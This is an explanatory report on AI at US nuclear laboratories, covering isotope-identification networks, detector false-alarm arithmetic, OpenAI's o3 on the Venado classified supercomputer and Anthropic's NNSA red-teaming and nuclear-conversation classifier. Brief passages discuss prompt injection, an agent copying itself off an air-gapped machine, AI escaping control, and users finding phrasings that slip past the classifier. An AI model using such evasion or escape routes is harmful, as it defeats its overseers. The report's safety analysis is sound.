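Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. Caesium-137 emits them at 662 kiloelectronvolts, for instance, and cobalt-60 at 1,173 and 1,332. A detector counts the rays at each energy to produce a spectrum, which an analyst or a program can compare with those of known isotopes. Many rays leave only part of their energy in the detector, which blurs the spectrum, and soil and concrete add gamma rays of their own.

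Measuring and labelling enough real spectra to train a network is slow and expensive, so researchers usually simulate them. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, they trained networks on 1.4 million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes and tested them on real spectra from handheld detectors, with some sources bare and others behind steel, lead or polyethylene. With a lanthanum bromide detector, one network identified 75 per cent of the test spectra correctly. The same kind of network trained on labelled real spectra identified every test spectrum correctly, so the first network's errors came from differences between the simulated and real spectra.

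Their remedy uses real spectra without labels, which are much easier to collect. The network turns each spectrum into a list of numbers, $z$, and then uses that list to choose an isotope. Lalor and colleagues trained the network to classify the simulated spectra correctly while also producing similar lists for simulated and real spectra. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(z_i^{\text{sim}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(z_j^{\text{real}}) \right\|^2$$

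The first term, $L_{\text{class}}$, is the error in classifying simulated spectra. The second is the distance between the average of the $n$ simulated lists and the average of the $m$ real ones. The function $\varphi$ expands each list so that the averages also reflect how spread out the lists are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. For example, if the simulations make every peak slightly too narrow, the second term pushes the network to ignore peak width.

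This raised the accuracy from 75 to 90 per cent. Across five network designs and two kinds of detector, the best method for each raised it by an average of 14.9 percentage points. The task was fairly easy because the signals were strong and each spectrum contained only one isotope. Lalor and colleagues also divided the real spectra at random, so the test spectra came from the same set of measurements as those used for adaptation. In a harder trial, they adapted a network from one simulation program to another, with mixtures of up to 14 isotopes. The same network design recovered about a sixth of the accuracy it had lost, compared with three-fifths in the trial with real spectra.

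Searching for a hidden source in a city is harder still, because a moving detector may pass the source in seconds. In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026) used a simulated benchmark made by Oak Ridge, Berkeley, Los Alamos and Louisiana State University. It has 600 drives of about an hour each, half for training and half for testing. The drives go past shops and parks, over a bridge and through a tunnel. The sources include medical and industrial isotopes, natural radioactive material, uranium and plutonium. Bachleda and colleagues stacked several consecutive spectra and fed them to a convolutional network as if they were the red, green and blue layers of a photograph.

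They compared it with an older method, non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each spectrum as a sum of a few background patterns and checks whether adding the pattern of a known source improves the fit. The table shows the percentage of sources each method detected when the researchers limited the false-alarm rate.

| Limit on false alarms | Neural network (%) | Older method (%) |
|---|---|---|
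| One per hour | 43 | 42 |
| One per four hours | 21 | 33 |
| One per eight hours | 16 | 30 |

The benchmark's designers deliberately made the sources faint, so low percentages are expected. But the network lost far more correct detections than the older method did as the limit on false alarms became stricter. To reduce false alarms, the researchers ignored any alarm below a certain confidence level, and many of the network's mistakes must have had confidence scores nearly as high as those of its correct detections. The network did better than the older method with nuclear materials, correctly identifying 31 per cent at the loosest limit, compared with 21 per cent. The older method was better with industrial isotopes, whose sharp, separate peaks are easy to match to a template.

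Even one false alarm an hour is a lot for a real patrol. A detector in the benchmark passes about nine sources an hour, judging by the share of background in the training data, so the network finds about four sources for each false alarm. A real patrol might pass one dangerous source in 1,000 hours of driving, or none. Over those hours, the network at the same settings could raise up to 1,000 false alarms, and it would have a 43 per cent chance of finding the source if there was one.

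### Ten real events in a million

The same problem affects any search for something rare. Suppose a monitoring system examines a million ordinary events and ten real ones, such as secret nuclear tests. It catches 95 per cent of the real events and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of the ordinary ones. On average, that makes 9.5 finds and 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

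$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001} = \frac{9.5}{1{,}009.5} \approx 0.9\%$$

The system classifies 99.9 per cent of all events correctly, but more than 99 in 100 of its alarms are false. A system that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999 per cent of the time. Catching all ten real events would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to almost 9 per cent.

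A detector like this can still be very useful if people check what it finds. At five minutes per event, analysts would need over 80,000 hours to review all million events, but about 84 hours to review the alarms. Acting on an alarm without checking it is dangerous, for instance if one country accuses another of a nuclear test. The same arithmetic applies to software that screens chatbot conversations for dangerous nuclear questions, because nearly all users are harmless.

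A second sensor can do more than a better first one. Suppose that it has the same error rates, that its errors have nothing to do with the first sensor's, and that the system raises an alarm only when both agree. The number of false alarms falls to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 = 1$$

The pair detects $10 \times 0.95 \times 0.95$, or about nine, of the real events. So nine alarms in ten are now real, but the pair misses about half an event more on average than before.

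That result depends on the second sensor being wrong in only 0.1 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong. Two sensors often share a cause of error. A quarry blast shakes the ground and makes a low rumble in the air, so it can cause false alarms from both a seismometer and a microphone. Rain washes natural radioactive material out of the air, which raises the readings of every gamma-ray detector in the area, while the sound of the rain may disturb microphones. Two classifiers trained on the same simulations may also make the same mistakes. The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears, assuming the pair still finds nine real events.

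| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm | False alarms from the pair | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10 | 47% |
| 5% | 50 | 15% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |

If the second sensor repeats one in 20 of the first sensor's false alarms, the pair raises 50 times as many false alarms as independent sensors would. To know which row applies, developers have to record both sensors' output in the same place for a long time and count how often both are wrong at once. Multiplying the error rates from two separate tests will understate how often that happens.

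### Several sensors around one reactor

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has made such joint recordings around its High Flux Isotope Reactor, a research reactor that produces intense beams of neutrons. Scientists use it to make isotopes and study materials, according to *Maximum Likelihood Spectrum Decomposition for Isotope Identification and Quantification* (2021). The project, Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios (MINOS), aimed to infer what was happening at the reactor and a neighbouring radiochemical centre from sensors in and around them. *Curation and Dissemination of Complex Multi-modal Data Sets for Radiation Detection* (2025) lists measurements of electromagnetic signals, radiation, heat, ground vibration, low-frequency sound and infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. A separate radiation detector at the site entrance collected data for several years.

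An inspector monitoring a reactor site might want to know whether the reactor is running, when its operators changed the fuel or whether a shipment left the site. No single sensor can provide all of this information. Vibrations from pumps and fans may show that the cooling system is on, a heat sensor may show how hard it is working, and a radiation detector at the gate may pick up radioactive material that passes through.

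One way to combine such clues is to multiply odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{vibration} \mid \text{on})}{P(\text{vibration} \mid \text{off})} \times \frac{P(\text{heat} \mid \text{on})}{P(\text{heat} \mid \text{off})}$$

Suppose the odds that the reactor is on start even. If a certain vibration is 20 times as likely when the reactor is on, and a certain heat reading is 10 times as likely, the combined odds are 200 to 1, provided the two clues are independent. They may not be, because both may come from the same cooling system. Operators have to keep cooling a reactor's fuel after they shut it down, so both sensors could wrongly indicate that it is on. Once an analyst knows that the pumps are running, the heat reading adds little information, and the true odds may be closer to 20 to 1. A radiation reading comes from a different physical process, so it is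 more likely to add new information.

Oak Ridge is a convenient place to develop these methods because the operators know exactly when the reactor ran, so researchers can label the data. But tests there can easily overestimate how well the methods work. Readings taken a minute apart are almost identical, so a network can score well by memorizing the training data if researchers split the readings at random between training and testing. For a fair test, researchers would hold back whole periods of operation. Testing on a different reactor would be even better, because a network trained at Oak Ridge may have learned only the sound of that site's pumps. The recordings cover one site, however many years they span, and a foreign government would not supply labeled data from a secret reactor.

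### Inspecting manufactured parts

Inspectors can confirm defects in manufactured parts more easily than analysts can confirm nuclear activity. Livermore has developed a camera system for direct ink writing, a kind of 3D printing in which a nozzle lays down thin strands of soft material layer by layer. The laboratory uses this printing method to make cushions and pads whose stiffness depends on the width and spacing of the strands, so a break or a small change in width can spoil a part. Previously, inspectors had to wait until printing finished to X-ray the part or test it mechanically.

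The cameras photograph each layer as the printer lays it down. Software separates the newest strands from the background and finds the centre line of each. It then measures the width across that line, which also works for slanted and curved strands, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*. Zhang (2026), in *AI系统可让3D打印实现同步质检* ("AI system allows 3D printing to be inspected as it happens"), reports that people labelled nearly 15,000 images by hand to train the model and that the researchers tested it on 55 parts.

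The software's measurements were usually within a few micrometres of those made by people. For a strand a quarter of a millimetre wide, an error of 5 micrometres is 2 per cent. A person may need 20 minutes to an hour to measure one large image, while the software takes milliseconds and is about 100,000 times faster on average.

The speed made a new kind of inspection possible. The researchers mapped the strand width across one layer of a cushion 25 centimetres square, using about 2,500 images that would have taken weeks to measure by hand. The width changed gradually from one side to the other, probably because the print bed was tilted slightly relative to the nozzle. An average width for the whole part would not have revealed this, and the cushion was too large for a conventional CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays.

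These figures show how accurately the system measures a strand, but not how many broken strands it misses or how many good parts it would reject. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of images, it would raise two or three false alarms in every perfect layer of that cushion, and an operator might soon start ignoring them. The camera also records only the surface of each layer as it is printed, so it cannot detect a weak bond between layers or later damage. It can therefore reduce the need for X-rays and mechanical tests but not replace them entirely.

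Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked with the aerospace company RTX on detecting flaws in metal parts 3D-printed by melting powder with a laser. RTX printed a part several times while a near-infrared and a visible-light camera recorded the process. The researchers then CT-scanned the parts and aligned the scans with the camera images. An algorithm used the scans to label some of the flaws, and a person labelled the rest from visual cues in the camera data. GlobalSpec's *Machine learning-based flaw detection during additive manufacturing* gives a detection rate of 90 per cent.

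CT scans provide good labels because they show the inside of the part, including flaws that a camera may miss. Labels from camera images are weaker because a person will not label a flaw that leaves no visible trace during printing, and missing that flaw will not lower the software's measured detection rate. A 90 per cent detection rate is therefore much more informative if the researchers counted flaws with CT scans alone.

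Sandia National Laboratories is introducing AI to help inspect ceramic components for nuclear weapons. According to Sandia's *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections*, a new ultrasonic tool will replace a slow manual method, and the software will help flag anomalies. If inspectors check only the flagged parts, they will miss any flawed part that the software passes. Checking a random sample of the passed parts could catch some of these.

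### Few examples, new places and opponents

Researchers cannot stage nuclear tests to get more examples, the way factories can make defective parts on purpose. North Korea has carried out six tests, which is too few even to measure how good a detector is, and the recordings of many older tests by other countries exist only in analogue form.

The laboratories have several ways to add to the limited supply of explosion recordings. Barama and Kong include old analogue seismograms that have been digitised. Sandia National Laboratories' *Earthquake or underground explosion?* describes the Source Physics Experiments, in which the weapons laboratories set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. Carmichael and colleagues scaled down a few recordings of real explosions to produce thousands of combinations of explosion and background. They preferred this to simulation because too little is known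 about the high-frequency waves from small explosions. But a scaled-down recording of a large explosion only approximates a small one, and many copies of one explosion cannot show how much explosions vary.

For gamma rays, simulation works better, and the adaptation method of Lalor and colleagues has the clearest measured benefit of any of these remedies. It may be harder to use in the field than their results suggest, because their unlabelled real spectra included all 32 isotopes, while those from an ordinary street would be almost entirely background. Training a network to match its internal representations of street spectra to those of a balanced set of simulated isotopes could make it mistake harmless concrete for plutonium. Lalor and colleagues recognise such a change in the mix of isotopes as one kind of mismatch between training and use. They consider differences in the isotopes' own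 spectra, for example from a new background or a drifting detector, the hardest kind to correct.

Differences between sites and seasons often cause such mismatches. A detector tuned in a dry summer may raise false alarms in the autumn rain, and a seismic network trained on one region's geology may fail in another. QuakeXNet-2D's score on outside data suggests that some classifiers work well beyond the data they were trained on. Developers can also update a detector with recent local data, but if a secret plant is already running when monitoring begins, its emissions become part of the normal background, and a system that looks for changes will not detect them.

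Opponents can exploit all these weaknesses. They can put lead around a source, hide uranium among medical isotopes or run a reactor's pumps when the reactor is off. They can muffle a nuclear explosion in a large underground chamber. In principle, they could also wait for an earthquake to mask the explosion, although they would have to keep the device ready and fire it within about 100 seconds. Researchers have measured how detectors perform with standard shields and natural earthquakes, but average accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that a detector will work against an opponent who knows how it works and looks for the conditions in which it does worst.

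Combining different kinds of evidence makes a nuclear test harder to hide, because an opponent has to evade every sensor at once. Someone who conceals an explosion from seismometers still has to keep radioactive gas from escaping and hide the digging from satellites. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* describes a plan to have AI search satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government data together for signs of such activity. But an opponent can use a deep, well-sealed chamber to muffle the shock and trap the gas, so a seismometer and an air sampler, whose errors are normally unrelated, may both miss the same test.

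## OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer

In 2025 Los Alamos installed a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Venado supercomputer. Weapons scientists can ask it about almost anything, while the surrogates and detectors described so far each do one job. The people who built those tools know what data they learned from, but OpenAI trained its model on data that the laboratory did not choose.

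### From the agreement to the classified network

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would install one of the company's o-series models on Venado. These reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said from the start that Venado would move to a classified network and serve researchers from all three weapons laboratories. The two organisations had already worked together to test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

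OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), dealt mostly with civilian aims such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. It described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI called this use of its models "highly consequential". It promised to review nuclear uses selectively and to have researchers with security clearances advise on safety.

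OpenAI's o3 model, a successor to the o1 model the company had mentioned in January, arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating, who wrote the article, visited Los Alamos eight months later, so his account of the delivery presumably comes from people who were there.

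At first, scientists used o3 for many kinds of research. Both the weapons and the science programmes had invested in Venado, according to laboratory staff in Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024). Several universities were using the machine in early 2025. Moving Venado to the classified network cut off some science projects. Vox dates the move to August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on the classified network, but said only that the move had happened "earlier this year".

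The newest model publicly named as running on Venado is OpenAI's o3. In May 2026, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of Congress that Venado had run the "then-frontier" o3. Two months later, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) mentioned only "advanced reasoning models". Either Los Alamos still uses a model that OpenAI has since surpassed, or it has received newer ones without announcing them. Lehane called Venado an exception and urged the government to secure more computing power for frontier models, which would also give OpenAI more places to sell its products.

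### How a sealed copy works

With a copy of the weights and the right software, Venado can run the model without contacting OpenAI. Staff type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with ChatGPT, and neither the questions nor the answers go to the company. The weights do not change during a conversation, so the model does not retain secrets from its users, but any record of the conversation is as sensitive as the information in it.

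The separation also has disadvantages. OpenAI can look for misuse of its public chatbot and correct a fault for every user at once. On Venado, laboratory staff have to find faults, and someone has to carry in the corrected version. OpenAI cannot see what scientists ask, so its promised review of nuclear uses has to rely on the laboratory's descriptions or on visits by employees with security clearances. OpenAI has not explained in its announcements how the review works or whether it has ever refused a use.

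Vox reported that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data, and that records of old tests are training data for AI. Staff can now give o3 secret documents to work with on the classified network, though the laboratory still keeps some data on tapes because they are too sensitive even for an accessible network. This access does not mean that o3 has learned the test records. Training a model on them is a separate aim, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) lists "frontier-class" models built with weapons test data among the things that sustained investment would make possible.

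Whether a laboratory gives a model documents to consult or trains the model on them affects who may see which answers. To read a secret document, a person needs both a security clearance and a work-related reason, known as need-to-know. If software looks up documents for each question, it can first check which ones the user may open and give the model only those. Training mixes facts from all the documents into the model's weights, with no reliable record of where each fact came from. The laboratory would then have to train separate models for different groups, or restrict the model to people allowed to see all the documents it was trained on.

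Los Alamos has a second chatbot, Terrier, on its classified network for looking up documents. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes how Terrier connects archives that used to be separate, including records from the Colorado plant that once made most US plutonium pits. Researchers can use it to search more than two million documents. It returns results from the documents instead of a general AI-written answer, which makes its output easier to check. One obstacle in building it was making sure that users had the right clearance and need-to-know. Bartman reports that the team overcame this but does not explain how, and the public accounts of o3 on Venado do not describe the rules for access to the model.

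Classified AI work is also spreading beyond Venado. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, to connect its laboratories and production sites. It is the first cloud authorised to process Secret Restricted Data across the whole organisation, and it will host NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission. An air-gapped network can therefore span the country and give thousands of people access.

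### What staff use it for

The official example of the model's use is research on how plutonium ages. Los Alamos also mentions safeguards against biological threats. Neither the laboratory nor NNSA (2025), in its version of the August announcement, explains what the model contributes. A language model could summarise old reports, write code to analyse measurements or suggest why one sample differs from the rest, but it cannot measure plutonium or replace a physics simulation.

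Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that scientists can use Venado to give a simulated weapon a "disease" and blow it up in 1,000 different ways. These simulations rely on physics codes, which the laboratory was using long before it had OpenAI's o3. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI might help find explosives that are safer to handle or weapon parts that are easier to make. He did not report any results.

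The evidence about everyday use comes from personal accounts. Grider said demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Keating was not allowed to question the model, so he could not judge its answers himself. Vox disclosed that its parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI and said this did not affect its reporting.

Keating found the staff fairly relaxed about the dangers of AI. Geoff Fairchild, the AI office's deputy director, could not remember ever discussing with colleagues how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. Others were more worried. Earl Lawrence, the office's chief scientist, has spoken of "scary parts of this technology", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He also told Keating that the laboratory needs to think about how it trains young scientists, who used to learn by doing the routine work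 that AI can now do.

None of the announcements includes a measured benefit from running OpenAI's models on Venado. In August 2025 the laboratory credited the machine with breakthroughs in its first year, but o3 had been installed for, at most, the last part of that year. The laboratory also said that staff across the national laboratories used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications", a phrase it had already used in January, before installing any of the models on Venado. Kevin Weil of OpenAI, which supplies the models, predicted that work that once took years "could happen in months".

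Heavy demand suggests that scientists find the model useful, but it does not show that they work faster or make fewer mistakes. To test this, the laboratory could randomly assign people to do similar tasks with or without the model, time them, and have reviewers count the errors without knowing who had used it. It could then publish the times and error rates without revealing the tasks.

### What the air gap protects against

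The air gap keeps scientists' questions off OpenAI's servers and stops outsiders from attacking the model over the internet. It also keeps the model away from web pages that contain hidden instructions and would make it much harder for a malfunctioning agent to copy itself to an outside computer. These protections depend on people following the rules for moving files, because a disk that brings in an update could also bring in malicious software.

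The supercomputer's air gap does not make the models' answers more accurate. A model can still produce a false reference or misread a measurement, and present the result in confident language. Whether such errors cause harm depends largely on how carefully people check the answers, and relying on a model can make people less careful even as the model improves. For example, if a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and staff check every answer with a method that catches 80 per cent of errors, 10 errors remain. If a better model gives only 20 wrong answers, but staff trust it more and check only a quarter of its answers, they catch four errors on average and 16 remain.

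Dependence can also become a problem if the model is suddenly unavailable or an update changes how it behaves. Staff who have stopped writing their own analysis code may need time to start again and be less able to spot mistakes in the model's code. Grider told Keating that he hoped the laboratory could "get out of the code business" altogether, but for weapons simulations, somebody would still have to understand the code well enough to verify it.

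Isolating the computer from outside networks does not stop insiders, who already have access. Someone with a clearance who wants to steal secrets could ask a chatbot to find and summarise in minutes what would otherwise take weeks of reading. A summary in new words is also harder to trace to its source than a copied page. But the laboratory can record every question, which may reveal an employee's sudden interest in an unrelated programme.

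Even honest users can produce secret information by combining facts. A delivery schedule and a list of lorry routes may each be fairly harmless, but together they show where a shipment will be on a given day. Classification officers decide in advance which combinations are more sensitive than their parts, but they cannot do so for every combination a chatbot might produce. Two million documents form about two trillion pairs, and an answer may draw on more than two documents. The system would have to check the finished answer as well as the user's permission to open each document, because the user may have permission to open all of them.

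Los Alamos cannot fully inspect the model. It did not train o3, and the weights do not explain why the model gives a particular answer. Even the developers of such models only partly understand how they work. Jason Pruet, a physicist who was then director of the laboratory's AI office, acknowledged in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) that "we don't fully understand" the technology. Staff can test the model on many questions, but they may miss a fault that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test. An air gap would limit the damage from a hidden fault mainly by keeping information inside, but it would not stop the model from giving its users subtly bad advice.

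### The case for moving faster

In November 2025 three researchers connected with Los Alamos argued in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the laboratories were adapting too slowly (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). Their argument starts from the long lives of weapon systems. The first Columbia-class submarine is due in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a warhead usually takes a decade. Such plans assume that science will advance at a fairly predictable pace, and the researchers believe that AI has ended that predictability.

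They support this with three examples. At the pace of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. A weather model called FourCastNet ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that faster computers would have taken about 23 years to deliver. Another AI system identified nearly 400,000 stable materials, while researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

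AI also makes it cheap to try ideas that will probably fail. In the authors' example, six mathematicians who each earn $20,000 a month produce one promising idea for breaking codes in a year, at a cost of about $1.4 million. AI agents can generate and test 1,000 ideas for a few hundred dollars, or roughly 30 cents each. For the same money, the agents produce more successes if

$$\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{human}}} > \frac{c_{\text{AI}} + k}{c_{\text{human}} + k}$$

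Here $p$ is the chance that an idea works, $c$ is the cost of producing it and $k$ is the cost of checking it. If checking costs almost nothing, an AI idea can be nearly five million times less likely to succeed and still be worth trying. Generous and colleagues conclude that a country could gain a decisive advantage by trying enormous numbers of ideas, and that the United States cannot know what rivals might find unless it does the same.

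They therefore propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where agents would look for new threats and defences. They also want closer partnerships with AI companies, a separate organisation within the laboratories to try out new ways of working, and an air-gapped machine for studying AI that escapes human control. They argue that threats of retaliation might not deter such a system, because it may not fear punishment.

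The argument is strongest for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as those in mathematics. Lehane's letter cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. Generous and colleagues limit their cost argument to easily checked problems, but much of the laboratories' work is harder to check. If checking an idea required a $10 million experiment, then under the formula AI ideas would have to be at least 87 per cent as likely to succeed as human ones.

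The weather example, which is meant to represent the complex simulations behind nuclear weapons, has the same weakness. Forecasters can compare their predictions with real weather every day, while weapons scientists can check simulations of a whole weapon only against old test records. Most of the materials listed have been predicted by computer but not yet made in a laboratory. AI has clearly accelerated parts of science, but these examples are weaker evidence of how quickly a laboratory could trust a new weapon component.

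There is also little public evidence for the threat that the factory is meant to counter. Generous and colleagues guess that adversaries are using agents, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology each week. They acknowledge that, to their knowledge, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, but argue that a rival would keep one secret. That possibility is a good reason to investigate, but not a basis for deciding how large the effort should be, because rivals would be silent whether they had found a great deal or nothing.

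A factory that searches for new weapons could make the world more dangerous, because rivals might build their own and its discoveries could leak. The paper acknowledges that one of its proposals, to prepare many different means of attack, could set off a destabilising arms race. Pruet had told Dickman in March that he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with seeing AI as a traditional arms race, and that new international agreements might be the only way to manage the risks. The paper calls for agreements on military AI, but its immediate recommendations for the laboratories are about building capability.

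Los Alamos paid for the work, and the laboratories would receive much of the investment the paper proposes. The paper lists Jason Pruet as a guest scientist at Los Alamos and gives no other affiliation. According to a Product Hunt profile, he joined OpenAI in 2025 and is a member of its technical staff. OpenAI would benefit from the closer partnerships the paper recommends. These interests are a reason to want evidence from people with less to gain, though they do not make the argument wrong.

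Los Alamos has since opened an Artificial Intelligence Technology Laboratory, which it calls an "acceleration hub". The hub brings AI specialists and other scientists together to build tools, much as the paper proposed. Generous and colleagues wanted their new organisation to be free of the structures and policies that tie staff to old ways of working. Slow purchasing rules are an obvious target, but need-to-know checks and code validation also slow people down, and the paper does not explain which rules the new organisation should keep.

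## Anthropic and NNSA: testing a commercial model, then removing it

In July 2025 Anthropic extended its chatbot, Claude, to all of Livermore's roughly 10,000 staff. By then NNSA had spent more than a year testing whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In February 2026 an unrelated dispute over military uses of Claude threatened both projects.

### Secret answers

To test whether a chatbot gives away nuclear weapons secrets, someone has to ask it dangerous questions and judge the answers. If it correctly states the size of a weapon part, that figure may be Restricted Data, even if the model worked it out from public sources. A wrong figure is no use to a bomb-maker and may mislead one. A company employee who does not know the secret figure cannot tell whether the chatbot's answer is right. Officials who do know it cannot simply mark the employee's list of answers, because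 marking a figure as correct would reveal the secret.

Hiring people with security clearances solves only part of the problem. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). But cleared employees are not allowed to write secret facts into software that runs on ordinary servers and screens the public's conversations. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting its own analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological harm in July 2026. Those analysts will face the same limit.

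NNSA began its tests in April 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude models in a secure environment, playing the attacker and trying to get dangerous answers. Anthropic did not disclose the findings of this pilot, so the public does not know whether Claude ever produced a secret. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of the questions Claude answered correctly would help a bomb-maker. But NNSA could say whether newer models do better than older ones, or better than a person with a search engine, without publishing the questions.

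### A filter for nuclear conversations

The tests led to a tool that Anthropic could use without knowing nuclear secrets. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that separate conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff work with it. Anthropic explained in August 2025 that its staff had turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The classifier recognises worrying conversations but cannot be used to judge whether Claude's replies were correct.

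Checking the classifier raised the secrecy problem again, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated more than 300 artificial prompts from examples NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

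The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test set. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the share of harmful prompts must have been

$$\frac{1 - 0.962}{1 - 0.948} = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 73\%$$

That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 20. Among real users, even a much lower error rate could make most of its alarms false, as with the detectors of secret nuclear tests. Anthropic also does not say whether the final scores came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier. Reusing prompts would inflate the scores.

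The classifier's 5.2 per cent miss rate on harmful prompts is also hard to interpret. If the misses were random, someone who asked three harmful questions would go undetected about once in 7,000 attempts. But a classifier is more likely to miss particular phrasings, and a patient user could find one and keep using it.

In August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It raised some false alarms, for instance when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as discussion of the news. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations. It planned to share its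 approach with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, reported that Anthropic also wanted to block dangerous conversations, which would make false alarms more harmful, because an engineering student might lose an answer to a legitimate question.

### The order of 27 February 2026

Livermore adopted Claude after a pilot and a March 2025 event that introduced thousands of its scientists to the technology, FedScoop reported. Anthropic expected the wider rollout to support research on nuclear deterrence, materials and energy. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also had Claude, and FedScoop reported that Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding. Livermore's version, Claude for Enterprise, is an online service. Unlike the OpenAI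 model on Los Alamos's classified supercomputer, it stops working if the supplier closes the account.

The dispute began at the Pentagon, which had been using special national-security versions of Claude since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to all but those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also feared that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might collect far more information than anyone intended and so break laws that protect civil liberties.

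Pentagon officials replied that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that existing law already restricted the disputed uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing", according to *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026). The Pentagon offered to acknowledge those restrictions in writing, but Anthropic thought the wording contained loopholes. A defence official told reporters that Michael asked at one meeting whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The two sides gave very different accounts of that conversation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

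On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to keep and essential to the military.

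Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Shortly afterwards, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, as Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. If so, the dispute with Anthropic was partly about how firmly such limits should bind the Pentagon.

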